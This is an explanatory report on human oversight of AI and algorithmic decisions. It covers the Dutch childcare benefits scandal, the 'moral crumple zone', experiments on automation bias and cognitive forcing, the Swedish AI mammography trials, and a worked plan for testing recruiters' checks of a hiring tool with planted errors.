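In 2024, a second inquiry, by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), published its report. *Blind voor mens en recht*, or "blind to people and the law", blamed all three branches of the state. The broadcaster EO reports that the inquiry held parliament itself jointly responsible for passing bad laws.

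After the first inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least that amount. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. Compensation was evidently unfinished in 2025, when the government still had a state secretary for "recovery and benefits". *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025), a letter from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, mentions this post but concerns another of the tax authority's risk systems. The finance ministry had concluded that this system also broke privacy and security rules.

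### How much of the harm came from the model

The model influenced whom the office checked. The law and the office's policies largely determined what happened to those parents next.

| Cause | Effect on parents | Did it need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality indicator | A higher chance of a check for people without Dutch nationality | Yes |
| Selection for a check | Late payments and requests for documents | Yes, for the parents it selected |
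| All-or-nothing approach | Small mistakes became large debts | No |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | No personal repayment plan | No |
| Action against whole agencies | Parents lost benefits before anyone had examined their case | No |
| Unanswered questions and lost documents | Parents could not show that they were entitled to the money | No |

The timing supports this division. By 2011, members of parliament had taken up the case of parents at one childcare agency, De Appelbloesem, but the model did not come into use until April 2013.

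If the office had chosen applications at random instead, it would have checked parents of different nationalities more evenly, but the parents it chose would have faced the same debts. If the law had been more lenient, the model would still have discriminated, but a high score would have led to a delay more often than to financial ruin.

The government said in its defence that the data protection authority had not found caseworkers ending benefits because of nationality. Amnesty International replied that selecting people for checks partly by nationality is itself discrimination. Both points can be true, but neither establishes how many parents fell into debt because of a high score. The remit of the 2020 inquiry did not include risk profiles, and Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model.

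### Four gaps that recur

Caseworkers had *responsibility without power*. They decided whether an application met the rules, but they couldn't change how the model selected people, and the law had no general hardship clause that would have let them make exceptions.

*Information stopped at organisational boundaries.* The finance ministry ran the benefit and the social affairs ministry set the policy. In 2013 officials at social affairs warned their minister that full repayment was a very heavy punishment for parents who had unknowingly accepted illegal offers of "free childcare". Two successive state secretaries at finance testified that they had not known the office was stopping benefits for whole groups. Earlier interviews with organisations found that faults are harder to trace in AI bought from another company. The Dutch tax authority built this model itself, but information still failed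 to reach the people who needed it.

Better reporting lines would have solved only part of this problem. The inquiry found that in several cases officials had withheld or delayed information to get a legal or political outcome they wanted.

*Each role relied on another.* The benefits office asked the courts to confirm its strict approach, and when they did, their approval became a reason to keep it. Parliament relied on ministers for information, and ministers relied on officials. Trusting a colleague or a court is often reasonable, but here each approval made the next person less likely to look at the parents' cases afresh.

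*Nobody measured whether the checks worked.* The office evaluated the model's technical performance, how staff handled the cases and how much money the checks brought in. The last measure is especially misleading, because money wrongly taken from a parent counts as a success until someone gives it back. An independent recheck of a random sample of the corrections would have shown roughly how many were wrong.

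### The moral crumple zone

When a system with several faults causes harm, the nearest person may get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, describes a person who, by accident or intention, "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions.

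*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian crossing the road in March 2018. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its designers had not prepared it to recognise someone crossing there. It spent about four seconds misclassifying the pedestrian, such as by labelling them a vehicle or a bicycle, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. The driver, not Uber, was held criminally liable.

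The driver was partly to blame, since someone watching the road might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job in which a person sat for 19 minutes with nothing to do and then had to react almost instantly. Chiodo and colleagues sort such failures into five groups: the machine, the process around it, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. They find all five in this case, so punishing the driver dealt with only one.

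The Dutch scandal fits the idea of a crumple zone less well. The 2020 inquiry did not examine the conduct of junior officials, and the people who resigned were ministers. Parents came closest to being the crumple zone because they bore the consequences of mistakes by childcare agencies and the benefits office, but this stretches the term because they were not operating the system.

### How the design affects legal responsibility

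Chiodo and colleagues also distinguish three ways of putting a person in the loop, and each has different consequences for responsibility. The hiring tool could use any of them:

- *Trivial monitoring*: the recruiter can only let the tool's decision go ahead or stop it.
- *Endpoint action*: the tool does its work, then the recruiter makes one real choice, such as whom to invite from a shortlist.
- *Involved interaction*: the tool and the recruiter go back and forth, for example with the tool asking whether a two-year gap matters for this job.

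They read Article 22 of the GDPR as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for decisions with serious effects, while a real choice at the end currently counts as meaningful oversight. They would like the law to encourage involved interaction, because a person who answers questions along the way can see and correct more of what goes into the result.

The drawback is that it becomes harder to say who caused a bad outcome. A recruiter's wrong pick from a shortlist is easy to identify, but if the recruiter has answered 20 questions and the tool has recalculated after each one, even a complete record may not show which answer led to the bad outcome. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

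It may be unavoidable when a court has to trace the harm to one decision, but the law doesn't always require that. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made employers pay in proportion to the exposure they were responsible for. A court could similarly divide liability between the hiring tool's developer and the firm that used it, but the shares would be harder to work out because there is no obvious equivalent of the amount of exposure.

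### The case for naming a responsible person

Fear of creating scapegoats can go too far, because people who know they will have to answer for a decision have a reason to examine it carefully, and anyone it harms knows whom to approach. Chiodo and colleagues accept that when one person approves an output at the end, it may be much easier to connect that person to the result.

The Dutch case offers some support for this view. The 2020 inquiry concluded that for too long nobody at the top of the civil service or government had both recognised how serious the problems were and taken responsibility for them as a whole. The work was split between two ministries, so each could treat the parents' debts as partly the other's concern.

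But naming someone as responsible would not have been enough. The state secretary for finance was publicly answerable for the benefits office throughout, yet two people who had held the post testified that they hadn't known what the office was doing. Making individual caseworkers answerable might even have made things worse, since a caseworker who feared criticism for missing fraud could have become stricter. In Poland's job centres, having to justify each override seems to have discouraged counsellors from correcting the computer.

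The argument is strongest when the named person can stop the system, receives the complaints and error figures directly, and has no savings target. At the firm with the hiring tool, that person would be the head of recruitment rather than the recruiter who has to click "approve".

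## Changes to oversight that have been tested

Researchers have tested several ways of helping people tell when an AI is wrong, usually by changing one thing at a time in a laboratory. A large Swedish trial changed how radiologists and an AI divided the work, and had better results than most.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* makes people record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, so the answer doesn't influence their first reading of the case. They can change their judgment after seeing the answer.

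Showing people an AI's recommendation later may reduce how much they defer to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But people who defer less may also reject more good advice, so it matters more whether they make fewer mistakes.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them saw the AI's answer first, and the other half decided first.

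All the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they caught 58% of its errors. Guessing would have caught about 50%.

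Physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, so some of them must have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. But they had become less confident in their initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

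Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people without it. The physicians failed the first standard when the AI was 90% accurate. Once the AI became less accurate, they met the first standard but failed the second.

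Few real systems would go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and the physicians had no patient to examine. The comparison in the last block also used only 24 people in each group and ten recordings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deciding first is not a reliable safeguard, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

Whether the AI or the clinician went first also made little difference in a trial with a more reliable AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. The clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without the AI. The difference between the first two scores wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points or more.

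Clinicians could also influence the AI. When they went first and gave the AI their answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A firm that makes recruiters decide first should therefore also hide their decisions from the tool.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let people judge advice by its reasons. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of an AI's advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time. Across all the displays, participants rejected about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice.

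In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with lay people on tutoring decisions, explanations did not protect people from wrong AI advice. People who saw wrong suggestions did worse than those who had no AI, whether the AI gave only its answer or added written reasoning or highlighted text. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. The researcher who proposed randomised trials in The Parliament Magazine also reported an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

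*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work which found that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A recruiter using the hiring tool would find it hard to check an explanation like "limited recent experience", even though it sounds reasonable. "Two-year gap: minus 15 points" would show the recruiter exactly what to question, as long as it accurately reflects how the tool works.

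### Confidence scores and uncertain cases

Confidence scores are meant to draw attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which they seem to have worked. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

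The case ratings were probably more useful than the general accuracy figure, since a similar figure hadn't protected the physicians listening to heart sounds, but the trial did not test the two separately. The ratings came from three other language models, so they were closer to a second opinion than to ChatGPT's own confidence. For the hiring tool, a second opinion would help less if the other models also marked down applicants for career gaps.

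A firm could go further and send people only the cases the AI is uncertain about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 low-confidence items. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence was a useful warning. But showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped mainly on the items it had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On the items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. The arrangement also shares a weakness with the insurance tool's threshold, because nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes.

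### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial of 105,934 women compared this with an arrangement in which AI helped to decide how many radiologists would read each one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

- The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
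- One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
- For scores of 8 or more, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks.
- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone.

The final results appeared in The Lancet in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity), so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. An earlier interim analysis of about 80,000 women found 44% fewer readings with AI (46,345) than without it (83,231).

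Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement led to at most 20% more of them, and it did.

Here, a radiologist still read every examination, and the AI mainly directed the second reader's attention. In a simple final check, a radiologist would only have approved or rejected the AI's verdict. In earlier studies of the same software, the examinations that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. If six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, about one in 19 examinations in that group would show one, compared with one in 167 overall, so a second reader is much more likely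 to encounter a cancer there.

AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results don't support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial could not test replacement, because it had no group where the AI worked alone. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks. All the reading took place at one centre, where most of the radiologists were very experienced.

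Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as a third reader. The two radiologists could not see its results, so it could not influence their first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score sent an examination to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

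A hiring firm could borrow from both designs by having one recruiter read every application and a second read those most likely to be wrongly rejected. This would take more work than rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications, whereas the Swedish programme saved work because it had started with two readers.

### Planting known errors

Many airports insert stored pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners get little feedback and become less inclined to report them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

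With the planted pictures, screeners see threats more often and learn immediately whether they caught one. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Airports have mainly used the method for training and monitoring. Even if it doesn't make screeners more attentive, it lets their employer measure what share of the planted threats they catch, as Anthropic did with planted commands for people supervising coding agents.

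That catch rate depends on which errors the employer plants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or *silent defects* (faults in work that seems fine). Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. An employer that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate how well its staff check.

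### Training and limits on workload

Training meant to teach people when to doubt an AI doesn't fully protect them from bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those randomly assigned to receive flawed advice from ChatGPT scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice. The course may still have reduced the effect of the flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

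Other training aims to improve ethical judgment. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) piloted discussions in which each participant chose the risk of an AI system they considered most important, then heard the others' choices. Such discussions might help a developer's team think of career gaps before testing. The pilots did not measure whether participants caught more errors.

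Workload limits are meant to keep people's attention from fading. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Their detection rate dropped by 2% and then fell faster as the shift went on. Breaks can help performance recover.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses, but the workshops did not test whether this caught more errors.

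### Laux's six principles

Democracies guard against incompetent or badly motivated officials with elections, courts and limited powers. Laux proposes similar protections for AI oversight in six principles of *institutionalised distrust*. The principles are mainly for public bodies, but they can also be applied to the hiring tool.

| Principle | What it could mean for the hiring tool | Has anyone tried it? |
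|---|---|---|
| Justification | The firm shows evidence that its recruiters can catch errors | Yes, in research |
| Periodical mandates | The firm changes its outside auditor every few years | Laux gives no test of it for AI |
| Collective decisions | Several people judge difficult applications | Yes, in mammography |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single auditor has the final word, and others with similar expertise can check its work | Partly: OpenAI uses several assessors, with unknown effect |
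| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can appeal or sue | Yes, through courts and bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board |
| Transparency | The firm publishes how its checks work and how many errors they catch | Partly: registers and bias audits mostly describe the tools |

Laux argues from democratic theory and did not test the principles. All of them should improve overseers' incentives, but their effect on competence is less certain. For example, a group can correct its members' mistakes or amplify them.

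The best evidence is for having more than one person make a decision. Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading of mammograms found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, though a second reader can add false alarms. Laux doubts that two people are enough to average out individual errors and would add a third to the AI Act's two-person check of biometric matches.

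### Testing oversight before deployment

The principle of justification builds on a proposal by the researcher Ben Green that public bodies should justify their use of an algorithm in writing and back any planned human oversight with experimental evidence. The article in The Parliament Magazine that called for randomised trials went further, arguing that nobody should use a system in its current form if people could not prevent its biases.

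The AI Act did not require such trials. Laux supports testing but warns that it works best where people agree on the right outcome. People usually agree about injuries but often disagree about fairness, and a precise test result could hide that disagreement.

The Swedish trial shows that such a test is possible in real work, with a safety check partway through. But it can take years. The first women joined in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, by which time a developer may have replaced its product several times. Testing reviewers with planted errors gives a quicker but narrower answer. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, calls a review step that nobody has tested merely "a signature" and recommends planted errors to executives who rely on human review.

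### A measurement plan for the hiring tool

Suppose a firm with ten recruiters expects 6,000 applications over three months, and the tool recommends an interview for scores of 60 or more. The firm first has to define what counts as an error. It could write down the requirements for each job and state that a career gap alone is not a reason to reject an applicant. Otherwise it might judge recruiters by the same biased ratings used to train the tool.

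The firm then randomly assigns 2,000 applications to each of three arrangements: recruiters see no score, see the score from the start, or decide first and then see it. Testing the tool alone needs no separate group, because the firm can record the tool's recommendation for every application.

For each application, the firm should log:

- the CV, the score, the version of the tool and when the recruiter saw the score;
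- the recruiter's first and final decisions;
- how long the recruiter had the file open and how many applications they had already handled that day;
- how difficult the case was, which studies often leave out, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

Recruiters should be asked to record their reasons for a random sample of decisions, not just for overrides, so that disagreeing with the tool doesn't create extra work. Asking them whether they trust the tool is no substitute for these records. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

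#### Which errors to plant

Each month, every recruiter also gets eight invented applications with scores, four of them wrong. These might include:

| Invented applicant | Score shown | Right decision | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well qualified, two-year gap | 52 instead of 67 | Interview | Whether recruiters catch the career-gap penalty |
| Equally qualified, no gap | 52 instead of 67 | Interview | Whether they catch the same error more often without a gap |
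| Lacks a required licence | 85 instead of 30 | Reject | Whether they catch scores that are too high |
| Two-year gap, lacks a required licence | 30, correctly | Reject | Whether they override a correct score |

The firm should tell recruiters that it plants errors, but not which applications are invented. After three months, the recruiters together will have seen 120 wrong scores. If they catch 72, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Each recruiter will have seen only 12, which gives a margin of about 28 points, so the firm shouldn't use the results to rank individuals.

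#### Which outcomes to compare

The firm can start by examining recruiters' overrides of real recommendations. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so checking reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. To find out, two experienced assessors can judge the same cases without seeing the scores or the recruiters' decisions.

Suppose recruiters who see the score from the start override 205 of their 2,000 recommendations, and the assessors find that 120 of those overrides are correct. The recruiters have removed 120 errors and added 85, leaving 35 fewer errors overall. This reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. With 400 applications, the same rates would give 24 correct overrides and 17 wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

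To estimate how many errors the recruiters missed, the assessors also read a random 300 of the 1,795 recommendations that nobody changed. If 30 of the 300 are wrong, the recruiters missed about 180 errors in total. Adding the 120 they corrected, the tool made about 300 errors, and the recruiters caught 40% of them. They also wrongly changed 5% of the tool's 1,700 correct recommendations. The final error rate is about 13%, compared with 15% for the tool alone. The planted errors were probably too easy to spot, because recruiters caught 60% of them but only 40% of the real ones.

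Next, the assessors read a random sample of decisions from the recruiters who saw no scores. If only 11% of those decisions are wrong, the firm would do better without the tool, even though its recruiters improve on the tool's recommendations. Comparing the other two arrangements shows whether it helps at this firm for recruiters to decide before they see the score. The firm should repeat each comparison for applicants with career gaps.

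The assessors may share the recruiters' assumptions, so the firm should also interview a random sample of rejected applicants. It should decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, if recruiters miss more than half of the planted career-gap errors, the firm could hide the scores until the developer has removed the penalty, then repeat the test on the new version.
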